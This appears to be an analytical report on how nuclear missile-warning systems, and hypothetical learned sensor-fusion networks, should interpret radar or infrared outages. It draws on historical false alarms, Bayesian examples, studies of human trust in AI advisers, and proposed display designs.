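| Jamming (sending radio noise at a radar) | Noise hides real echoes | A burst of radio waves from the Sun |
| Cyberattack | The feed stops, freezes or carries false readings | A software fault |
| Dazzling (aiming a laser at an infrared satellite) | Glare hides part of the scene | A large gas fire |
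| High-altitude nuclear explosion | Radar and infrared may both fail | No close match |

A nuclear explosion high above the Earth strips electrons from atoms in the upper atmosphere, and the resulting charged layer absorbs and bends radar waves. The explosion's glow can also hide a missile's plume from an infrared satellite. The Space Review's *The origins and evolution of the Defense Support Program (part 2)* reports that X-rays from nuclear tests disturbed the power supply of the first US infrared warning satellites and made their main sensors temporarily useless. The Air Force modified later sensors to reduce the problem.

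Dual phenomenology relies on infrared and radar having different weaknesses, but a nuclear explosion could disrupt both. The risk may grow as the United States replaces its warning satellites. *Space Force mulling nuclear protection for missile-tracking satellites* (Albon, 2024) reports that the older satellites can withstand nuclear effects. The Space Force plans to eventually rely on large numbers of smaller satellites, and the officer in charge of buying them acknowledged that the service had so far put less effort into protecting them. In November 2026, *Russia Has Nuclear Satellite Ready for Launch by End of 2026* (Militarnyi, 2026) reported that Germany's space command had warned that Russia could put a nuclear-armed satellite into orbit by the end of the year.

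### Lost contact with Thule, 1961

Before dawn on 24 November 1961, the headquarters of Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Omaha, which controlled US nuclear bombers, lost contact with the missile-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. Officers tried to call the air-defence headquarters in Colorado Springs, but that line was dead too.

*4-Minute Nightmare* (Fryklund, 1962), a newspaper report published four months later, describes how the officers reasoned. They knew that destroying the radars would be a logical first move in a Soviet attack. A fault also seemed unlikely, because duplicate circuits were supposed to prevent the radar link and the headquarters link from failing together. But intelligence showed no preparations for an attack, and the Soviet Union had too few missiles and bombers to attack without being destroyed in return. In effect, the officers were comparing two improbable explanations,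 as in the odds calculation.

General Thomas Power, the head of SAC, ordered the bombers to the runways but not into the air. Contact returned after just over four minutes. The order was a proportionate response to an uncertain warning, and SAC could easily reverse it. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* points out that nobody can recall a missile after launch.

The communications had failed, but the radar was unharmed. According to Fryklund, all the backup lines ran through one point, although the Pentagon withheld the exact cause. The Union of Concerned Scientists blames a single failed switch in Colorado belonging to AT&T, which had wrongly assured the government that it had provided separate circuits. Phillips, in *20 Mishaps That Might Have Started a Nuclear War*, blames an overheated motor at a relay station in Colorado.

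The accounts differ on other points too. Phillips writes that SAC lost contact with three radar sites, including Fylingdales in England. But a declassified history by the US Air Force's Air Defense Command shows that Fylingdales did not begin operating until September 1963, so the number must be wrong. Phillips and the Union of Concerned Scientists both report that a US bomber flying near Thule contacted the radar site and confirmed that it was safe. Fryklund does not mention the bomber and says only that communications resumed.

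The Air Defense Command history also helps explain how one fault could have such wide effects. Thule had two separate routes to Colorado Springs, one by undersea cable and one by radio, and the second had become fully operational only ten weeks earlier. But SAC, in Omaha, received its warning data from Colorado Springs, including the status of each radar site. A break between Colorado Springs and Omaha could therefore cut off both the radar data and the status information needed to explain its loss.

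Suppose each of two lines is down for one hour in every thousand. If they fail independently, both will be down at once for one hour in a million, and a double failure is very strong evidence of an attack. If every failure happens at a relay station they share, both will be down at once for one hour in a thousand. Officers who believed the lines were independent would then overstate the evidence a thousandfold.

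By 1968, the United States had three ways to check on Thule: direct radio, a radio link through a bomber flying nearby, and a "bomb alarm" that detected the flash of a nuclear explosion. On 21 January that year, the bomber caught fire and crashed seven miles from the base with nuclear weapons on board. The weapons' conventional explosives went off without causing a nuclear explosion. Phillips argues that a nuclear explosion would have made all three channels give the same indications as an attack, even though the cause would have been the crash of the aircraft that provided one of them.

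### Outages with an observable cause

On 23 May 1967, all three Arctic warning sites, which by then included Fylingdales, appeared to be jammed. The United States considered jamming these radars an act of war. According to the American Geophysical Union's *1967 solar storm nearly took US to brink of war* (2016), commanders suspected the Soviet Union and put additional nuclear forces on standby to launch. Earth Magazine's *Benchmarks* article adds that the Six-Day War was about to begin.

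The real cause was a huge solar flare, which had sent out radio waves at levels nobody had recorded before. When the command post asked the duty forecaster, Arnold Snyder, about solar activity, he replied, "Yes, half the sun has blown away." All three sites were in sunlight, and the interference faded as the Sun's radio emissions did. The study behind the report, whose authors include retired Air Force weather officers, concludes that this information probably reached commanders in time to stop further military action, but the records it cites are inconclusive.

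Once the flare is known, the ratio is close to 1, because such a strong burst of radio waves would make the radars fail whether or not an attack was under way. An observed event now explains the outage, so the missingness is no longer informative. In the warning example, the probability of attack after an infrared alarm would fall from 0.83 back to 0.087. It would not fall further, because knowing why the radar is off does not reveal what it would have detected.

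Phillips describes a case from November 1965 in which equipment reported missing data as an attack. Bomb alarms near US cities and military sites controlled coloured lights at command posts. Green meant normal, red meant a nuclear explosion, and yellow meant that the alarm was not working or had lost contact. When a power cut hit the north-eastern United States, every alarm in the area should have shown yellow, but two in different cities showed red because of circuit faults that the power cut exposed. The command centre of the Office of Emergency Planning, a civilian agency, went on full alert.

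In the mid-1970s, an unexplained bright light struck a US infrared warning satellite over the Indian Ocean several times. Some people initially blamed a Soviet laser. The Space Review reports that the Pentagon later backed away from this explanation and decided that massive gas fires could have blinded the satellite. Phillips treats a burning gas pipeline as the established cause, with more certainty than the Pentagon expressed. It is unclear how much warning coverage the United States lost during these episodes.

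The fear of lasers still led the Air Force to modify some later sensors to make them harder to blind. Laser Focus World's *Pentagon seeks to detect laser attacks on satellites* describes experiments on detecting such attacks. A satellite that could identify laser light would help officers tell an attack from a fire. According to the same article, the Soviet laser attack that US officials had feared never happened.

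### Russia's satellite gap, 2014–2015

Russia lost its infrared coverage gradually. Its only warning satellite in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above one point on the equator, stopped working in 2014. The last two in high, elongated orbits stopped in January 2015, according to The Space Report, leaving Russia with no satellites that could detect missile launches. Even while these two worked, each could watch for US launches for only about six hours a day, so together they left at least half of each day uncovered.

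Gizmodo's *One of Russia's Last Remaining Early-Warning Satellites Just Died* argued in 2014 that the loss had raised the risk of a false alarm setting off a nuclear attack. A calmer view is that Russia lost less than the United States would have in the same position, because Russia's satellites had never provided reliable, continuous coverage. Both views can be right, because the loss could have raised the risk, but by less than a similar loss would have for the United States.

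These outages came from ageing satellites and a power fault, so they gave Russian officers little reason to suspect an attack. But they removed a source of reassurance. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* says the more important strategic role of warning satellites is to reassure leaders that they are not under nuclear attack. In the 1979 training-tape incident, US officials stood down after six minutes, when satellite data had not confirmed the supposed attack.

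Russia had used its satellites in the same way. In January 1995, its radar detected a Norwegian research rocket that resembled a missile from a US submarine, and its nuclear forces went on full alert. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that Russian satellites watching US missile fields showed no further launches, and leaders then declared a false alarm. The satellites gave evidence against a larger attack, though they could not show that the single rocket was harmless.

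In the invented example from earlier, a radar track alone gives a probability of attack of 0.083. If a working infrared satellite should have detected a launch and did not, the probability falls to 0.0045. If the satellite has failed, the probability stays at 0.083, about eighteen times higher, even though the failure has nothing to do with an attack.

### Iran's strikes on radars, 2026

The war between the United States and Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, is the clearest recent case of an enemy deliberately destroying warning sensors. *Iran targeted US air defenses then hit aircraft and buildings* (Reo, Magdy and Toropin, 2026), an Associated Press analysis, traces the damage using satellite images and interviews with four regional officials. Within two days, Iran had destroyed the protective enclosures around US radars in Kuwait and Bahrain. It also hit portable radars in Saudi Arabia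 and Jordan.

The most valuable losses were in Jordan and Qatar. The radar in Jordan, which was reportedly destroyed, was one of only 13 of its type that the US Army owned, each worth about half a billion dollars. The radar in Qatar is an AN/FPS-132, a type the United States also uses for nuclear warning. Qatar bought it in a $1.1 billion deal in 2013, and it seems to have been the only one in the region. Reo and colleagues found significant damage but could not establish whether Iran had destroyed it. US Central Command declined to comment, and delays in the release of satellite images have made independent checks harder.

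Analysts saw the strikes as part of a conventional campaign. One told Reo and colleagues that Iran probably wanted to make it harder for the United States and its allies to respond to further strikes. In Scanlon (2026), Kelly Grieco of the Stimson Center, a think tank, described deliberate attacks on radars, communications, refuelling aircraft and a surveillance plane, all of which US air operations depend on. Joe Costa of the Atlantic Council, also a think tank, noted that stationary equipment is easier to hit than aircraft in flight.

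The radar losses were strong evidence that more conventional attacks would follow. After hitting the radars, Iran carried out more than 50 successful strikes on 18 locations in the first month. The losses were very weak evidence of a nuclear attack, because Iran had no known nuclear weapons. A network therefore cannot use one fixed likelihood ratio for "radar off". The ratio would have to depend on the kind of attack and on who the enemy is.

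Officers who expect to lose a site in a conventional war have little reason to treat its loss as a sign of something worse. Iranian missiles also knocked out the US air operations centre in Qatar, but the United States had expected the attack and was already running the air campaign from South Carolina. Gordon (2026) reports in *US Air Operations Center in Qatar Was Severely Damaged by Iran* that the campaign continued without interruption.

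### Could a conventional strike look like the start of a nuclear war?

Some analysts fear that an attack on warning sensors in a conventional war could lead to a nuclear one, because many sensors are used in both kinds of war. US infrared satellites are used to detect nuclear attacks, but they also detected every Scud missile that Iraq launched in the 1991 Gulf War, according to PBS, and their warnings went to air-defence batteries in Israel and Saudi Arabia. In a history of anti-satellite weapons, the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019) warns that losing an important satellite can quickly escalate a conflict.

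An enemy in a conventional war therefore has good reason to attack these satellites. But the country that loses them may suspect that the enemy is preparing a nuclear strike, as SAC officers did in 1961. If that country puts its nuclear forces on alert, the enemy may notice and do the same. Phillips points out that each side's precautions could then seem to confirm the other's fears.

One reply is that sensor losses in wartime are weak evidence of a nuclear attack because they are common. The calculation supports this only if officers adjust quickly to the new rate of losses. The risk of reading too much into a loss is greatest at the first strike of a war, when officers may still be judging it by peacetime standards.

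A crisis can also cause gaps in warning information without an attack. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, radar operators in New Jersey mistook a satellite for a missile from Cuba while they were running a test tape. The radars that should have provided a second check were not operating, and the facility that normally gave notice of passing satellites had other work because of the crisis. Such disruptions give officers another reason to be cautious about reading an outage during a crisis as evidence of an attack.

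A second reply is that an enemy planning a surprise nuclear attack might leave the sensors alone, because destroying them would itself give a warning. If the radar would be off in only 5% of nuclear attacks instead of 50%, and is still off 1% of the time otherwise, the probability of an attack after an infrared alarm and a radar outage falls from 0.83 to 0.32. Nobody knows whether 5% or 50% is closer to the truth, because that depends on the enemy's plans and perhaps on how the enemy expects officers to interpret an outage.

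The 2026 war gives some support to the sceptics, since Iran attacked many warning radars and the analysts quoted in these reports saw a conventional purpose. But the war is a poor test of the argument, which mainly concerns wars between nuclear powers. Russian or Chinese strikes on satellites used to detect attacks on the United States would be much harder to dismiss as serving only a conventional purpose.

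Large constellations of small satellites could reduce the danger, because losing one or two would leave most of the coverage intact. An enemy would gain less from a limited attack, and officers would have less reason to fear that a nuclear strike would follow it. But a nuclear explosion in orbit could still disable many poorly protected satellites at once, leaving officers without much of their infrared coverage before they knew whether missiles were on the way.

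## What could learned fusion report if radar or infrared coverage failed in a nuclear crisis?

Any answer to this question is an inference, because no published study appears to have tested what a learned missile-warning model outputs when its radar or infrared input is switched off. Militaries may have run such tests in secret.

*HIFR-Net*, by Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025), is the closest public work to that test, though it differs in important ways. They fused radar profiles with infrared images to recognise airborne targets, which is a different task from judging whether an attack is under way. Their network was 98.65% accurate, and they describe it as robust to a missing input.

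Two theses from the US Naval Postgraduate School simulated missile defence. Humali (2006), in *Sensor fusion for boost phase interception of ballistic missiles*, compared four ways of combining radar and satellite infrared to locate a missile while its engine burns. *Electronic attack and sensor fusion techniques for boot-phase defense* (2006) subjected simulated radars to jamming and decoys, then measured the error in the fused position. Both theses estimated a missile's position, which is not the same as judging an attack. *A Weighted Decision-Level Fusion Architecture for Ballistic Target Classification in Midcourse Phase* did use learning algorithms to recognise simulated warheads, and weighted each sensor by its current reliability, but all its sensors were radars.

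The scenarios below therefore combine the known timing of the sensors with behaviours that researchers have measured in other fields.

### The assumptions

The earlier invented example put the odds of an attack at 1 to 1,000 before any sensor reported. Officers in a crisis would start from higher odds, so these scenarios use 1 to 100 and keep the same sensor accuracies. When both sensors are working, an infrared alarm followed by a radar track gives a 0.99 probability of attack. If the radar has no track by the time it should, the probability is 0.09. The scenarios assume that an ordinary fault causes each outage, so the outage itself isn't evidence of an attack.

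The network could respond to the missing sensor in four ways:

- (a) It uses only the evidence present.
- (b) It treats the gap as an empty sky.
- (c) It fills in the absent sensor's reading and treats the result as a measurement.
- (d) It takes its answer from the remaining sensor, but reports the confidence it usually has with both.

### Radar fails before an infrared alarm

Suppose the radar fails five minutes before a missile launch. The fused probability was low and stays low, so the officer's screen may show no change.

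In minute 1, a satellite detects a plume. A network that uses only the infrared data reports a 0.49 probability that the alarm is real. A network that treats the missing radar data as evidence of an empty sky reports 0.09. A working radar could not have detected the missile yet either, so a network that ignores the time since launch would make the same mistake even if every sensor worked.

**Between minutes 2 and 5**, the engine burns out. The National Academies put the time from detection to burnout at as little as a minute for many missiles, and rarely more than 250 seconds even for slower ones. After burnout, neither sensor would have anything new to observe until about minute 15. The network has to keep the alarm in memory, because a network that processed each moment separately would indicate that the danger had passed.

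**Minute 15.** A working radar would now settle the question, moving the probability to 0.99 or 0.09. With the radar off, the four responses diverge:

- (a) The network still reports 0.49.
- (b) It still reports 0.09. An officer who expects the radar's result at about this time could mistake the low figure for that result.
- (c) It reports 0.99 if it fills in a track, and 0.09 if it fills in an empty sky. The first would look just like dual phenomenology at work.
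- (d) It reports "no attack" with 0.95 confidence, the average it would have here with both sensors working. The infrared barely favours that answer, and starting odds of 1 to 90 instead of 1 to 100 would change it to "attack" with nearly the same confidence.

Response (c) could be a deliberate design choice. *Missing Modality Completion for Multi Frequency Radar HRRP Recognition Using GAN* uses a generative network to make up for radar data lost to sensor failure or interference.

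### Infrared fails before a radar track

Now suppose that the radar works, but the infrared satellites stop sending data two minutes before the launch. Minute 1 passes without an alarm.

**From minute 1 to minute 14**, officers have no evidence either way. A network that uses only the evidence present keeps the probability of attack at its starting value of 0.01. One that treats the missing infrared data as if the sensor had seen no missiles reports 0.0005, twenty times lower. Both figures look like "no attack", so an officer could distinguish missing data from a reading of no missiles only if the screen also showed that the infrared was off.

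If infrared coverage returned at minute 8, the satellites would detect nothing, because the missile's engine would have burned out several minutes earlier. An availability flag that describes only the present would mark the infrared as working, and the network could wrongly treat the empty reading as evidence against a launch. The network also needs a record of when the satellites were off.

**Minute 15.** The radar reports a track:

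- (a) The probability rises from 0.01 to 0.47.
- (b) It rises only to 0.04, because the network discounts a real track that no infrared alarm preceded.
- (c) While the radar showed nothing, the network would have filled in a quiet infrared picture. Once the track appears, it may fill in a plume instead, and the probability jumps from 0.0005 to 0.99 in a single update.
- (d) The network reports "no attack" with 0.97 confidence, and slightly higher starting odds would again reverse the answer.

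Detection times could reveal that the plume was invented. A real plume should appear about fourteen minutes before the radar track, so an infrared detection that arrives with the track is suspicious. An officer would notice this only if the screen showed the time of each detection. The officer would also have little time to check, because Lewis's timeline leaves no time for a decision when the first warning comes from radar.

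### The outcomes compared

| What the network does | Probability of attack: infrared alarm, radar off | Probability of attack: radar track, infrared off | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the evidence present | 0.49 | 0.47 | No clear answer |
| Treats the gap as an empty sky | 0.09 | 0.04 | Missed attack |
| Fills in a detection | 0.99 | 0.99 | False appearance of two-sensor confirmation, and so a false alarm |
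| Fills in an empty reading | 0.09 | 0.04 | Missed attack |
| Keeps its usual confidence | 0.05 or 0.95 | 0.03 or 0.97 | Missed attack or false alarm |

During a real attack, a network that fills in the missing radar detection reports 0.99, which is right only by luck. If testers removed the radar only from simulated attacks, this network would get the best score in the table. They would find the fault only by also removing the radar during false infrared alarms.

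The first row shows the correct response, but it leaves officers with a probability near one half and only a few minutes to act. No fusion method can reduce that uncertainty without more evidence.

### How large is the attack?

Officers also need to know the size of an attack. Infrared satellites count launches by detecting each missile's plume, while radars count objects, and one missile can turn into several. *Sensor Fusion Architectures for Ballistic Missile Defense* (Maurer, Schirmer and colleagues, 2006) describes a missile that separates into a warhead, a booster and a control module, probably with debris and countermeasures around them. Telling these apart is difficult. In US tests in 1997 and 1998, an interceptor's sensor could not distinguish some of the objects from the mock warhead, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists (2019).

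Suppose infrared coverage has failed and radar tracks 30 objects. Ten missiles that each released one warhead, a booster and a control module would produce 30 objects, and so would five missiles that each released four warheads, a booster and a control module. The first attack has 10 warheads and the second has 20. A network that counts every object as a missile would report 30 missiles. A network that estimates the missing launch count would probably use the ratio of objects to missiles most common in its training data, and might not indicate that other counts fit the radar data equally well.

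If the radar is off instead, the launch count may be exact, but it does not show how many warheads each missile carries, so ten launches could mean 10 warheads or 40.

Partial infrared coverage could make a large attack look small. If the satellites can watch only half of the launch area, they might detect five of ten missiles. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite reported five incoming missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. bidt's *Risks of AI-based early warning and decision-making systems in missile defence* explains that he thought a US attack with only five missiles unlikely. He was right, but the same reasoning would fail if half of the infrared coverage were missing, because the five detected missiles could then be part of a larger attack. The network should report "at least five launches" and show which areas the satellites cannot watch.

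Adding the two sensors' counts together could also count one missile twice, if the network fails to match the missile's infrared plume to its radar track. Maurer and colleagues simulated a simpler version of this matching problem, in which two sensors each tracked the same three objects. When the sensors were poor at telling the objects apart, the probability the system gave to the correct pairing rose from one in six to only one in two after twelve rounds of measurements.

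### The case for fusion

Fusion is still useful in a crisis. A second working sensor turns an inconclusive 0.49 into 0.99 or 0.09, and a network can make that calculation immediately. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Fusion-based Target Recognition Systems* makes the general argument that different sensors have complementary strengths, so a system that combines them can greatly outperform one with a single sensor. But in Maurer and colleagues' simulation, the simplest form of fusion identified the warhead only marginally better than one sensor did, although it separated the warhead more clearly from the other objects.

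Fusion could also save time. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes the argument that more accurate and timely warning would give leaders longer to consider a response. Two extra minutes would roughly double the time Lewis estimates a president would have. *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer, 2025) argues that AI in early-warning systems could help prevent nuclear escalation, but only if people understand the risks better.

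A fused system can also keep working when a sensor fails, as MambaFusion did on the road. *Event Driven Fusion* (2019) paired a radar with a telescope. Its system compensated for a damaged sensor and did better than a system that ignored it. The damaged sensor supplied no useful evidence, so the improvement must have come from better use of the other one.

Some designs also make it easy to program the correct response to a missing sensor. Like the network that recognised written and spoken digits, Maurer and colleagues' system replaces the probability of a missing measurement with 1, so it uses only the available measurements.

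But the software needs an indication that the measurement is missing. US warning units already rate their sensors' coverage, so a fusion network could often receive this information. Faults that nobody has noticed yet are harder to handle. *Robust Multi-Modal Sensor Fusion* (2019) warns that even a partial sensor failure can greatly reduce performance unless the system detects it in time.

### Does the evidence from cars and chat models apply?

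The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2024) describes early-warning systems as relying on rule-based AI, which follows rules set by its developers and passes detections to human operators for validation. Present systems therefore may not depend on learned models, which is a good reason not to assume they would fail in the ways described above.

But written rules can also treat a missing signal as evidence. Schwartz and Horowitz describe Dead Hand, a semi-automatic Soviet system that monitored for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked for an active communications link to the country's leaders. If the link was inactive, the system treated the leaders as dead and gave an officer in a bunker the authority to launch nuclear weapons. After a single accidental explosion, a broken link could have given the officer that authority while the leaders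 were still alive.

US plans may also bring learned models closer to nuclear decisions. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe a 2022 Defense Department strategy that uses AI to analyse information for commanders. One of its five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command and control, though this is still far from letting a network judge whether an attack is under way.

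A second objection is that a car's sensors observe the same scene at the same time, while missile-warning sensors detect a missile one after another. This difference could help the network when the radar fails. In a realistic simulation of a Russian attack, infrared sensors detect each missile about fourteen minutes before radar does, so the training data would include many examples of infrared alone but almost none of a radar track without an earlier infrared alarm. A learned model might therefore perform worse without infrared than without radar, unless its designers withheld infrared data during training.

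The evidence from chat models is weaker, because they write free text and their failure rates vary greatly with the wording of a question.

These questions are hard to settle because there is no data from a real nuclear attack. MIT Lincoln Laboratory has developed software that generates large sets of simulated missile radar signatures for training and testing AI. The software can supply enough examples, but nobody can compare them with a real attack. Simulating two sensors is harder because both sets of measurements must match the same event. Maurer and colleagues produced matching measurements for simple missiles but reported that their tools could not yet do so for more advanced ones. They also warned that testing one of their radar models on the data used to build it could make it look too accurate.

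For the same reason, a simulator in which infrared and radar always agree would make filled-in radar data look more reliable than they are. Developers could still test for the basic errors now. *Research on data fusion in ballistic warning simulation system* (Cai, Zheng and Peng, 2006) describes a simulator built to compare ways of fusing infrared and radar. In principle, a tester could switch off either sensor in such a system.

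The arithmetic in the two scenarios applies to any model that makes these errors. How often a real warning network would make them is unknown.

### Would officers believe a single verdict?

bidt, a German research institute, argues that staff would have too little time to check a machine's decision and could "only believe what the machine delivers". But Petrov, its own example, did not believe the machine. Experiments have found both too much trust and too little.

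Tao, in *AI-nuclear integration*, gave 113 people five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. Each crisis came with 25 warning indicators, and participants had 105 seconds to decide whether to launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike. In the last one, the indicators looked low-risk, but an AI adviser put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended a strike. The results were:

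| What participants had | Share who launched |
|---|---|
| No AI adviser | 8.8% |
| An AI adviser that had been reliable so far | 31.4% |
| An AI adviser that had already made an obvious mistake | 9.1% |

This resembles a fused verdict that conflicts with the separate sensor readings. The groups were small, and the percentages correspond to 11 launches with the reliable adviser and three or four in each of the other groups. Most participants had no relevant expertise. No group had a human adviser, so people might have followed a person's advice just as readily.

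Military training may make people less likely to follow wrong AI advice. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 West Point cadets and 702 members of the public to identify aircraft, then gave them advice that was sometimes wrong. Across all trials, including those in which the advice was right, the cadets changed a judgement to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9% and the public in 9.0%. In trials where the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8% and 18%.

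Both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of all trials. Similar distrust in missile warning could lead officers to dismiss a warning of a real attack. The cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested. A warning network could fit that description after tests in which every sensor worked, and officers might then trust it too much during an outage.

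*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a larger study, found distrust to be the main problem. It tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments with a replica of a military targeting system. According to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants tended to distrust the algorithm, especially when a strike could cause heavy collateral damage. Explaining the algorithm's recommendations reduced the distrust and led to more thoughtful evaluations.

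None of these experiments tested how people respond when a machine gives no warning, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not measure such errors of omission. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a talk on safety reviews of civil nuclear plants, Stein (2026) describes how a reviewer may fail to act because the software raised no concern: "Silence is read as evidence." A network that treats a failed radar as an empty sky would invite this error, which is the one officers are least likely to investigate.

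### Design choices

Warning systems could avoid the worst outcomes by showing officers what lies behind the fused figure. In the first scenario, the screen at minute 16 might show:

| Source | Status | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Infrared | Working; alarm at minute 1 | Signs of an attack, at least ten launches |
| Radar | Off since five minutes before launch | No result |
| Combined | One sensor only | 0.49, unconfirmed |

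Separate models should assess the infrared and radar data, and neither should receive the other's output. Otherwise, one model's error could spread to the other, and their assessments would seem to agree independently. Tao recommends running AI advisers in parallel for the same reason. Training the models on different data would also make them less likely to share faults. The fused probability can appear beside the separate assessments, because officers under pressure may combine probabilities badly.

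**The report should show each sensor's coverage by place and time.** At minute 5, for example, it should show "Radar: too early to detect" instead of "Radar: no track". It should also show past gaps, because infrared satellites that come back online after a missile's engines burn out could detect nothing even though a launch had occurred.

**The system should not count a reconstructed input as confirmation from a second source.** If the network fills in radar data to keep its later stages running, the screen should mark the data as an estimate. In *Missing No More*, a paper on missing infrared, Zhang, Ma and colleagues describe generated infrared images as hard to control and interpret.

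**Officers could practise with failures.** In Tao's experiment, people who had seen the adviser make one obvious mistake were about as cautious as those who had no adviser. Drills could include a dead radar, a frozen one and a false track. They should also include simulated attacks that the network detects correctly with only one sensor, because officers who see only failures may learn to ignore a true warning.

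Three verdicts and a coverage map take longer to read than one number, leaving less time for a decision that must be made within a few minutes. Designers could reduce the delay by showing only the fused figure while both sensors work and agree, and opening the full display automatically when a sensor drops out or the verdicts conflict. But if a radar froze and the system didn't detect it, the screen would still show only the single number.
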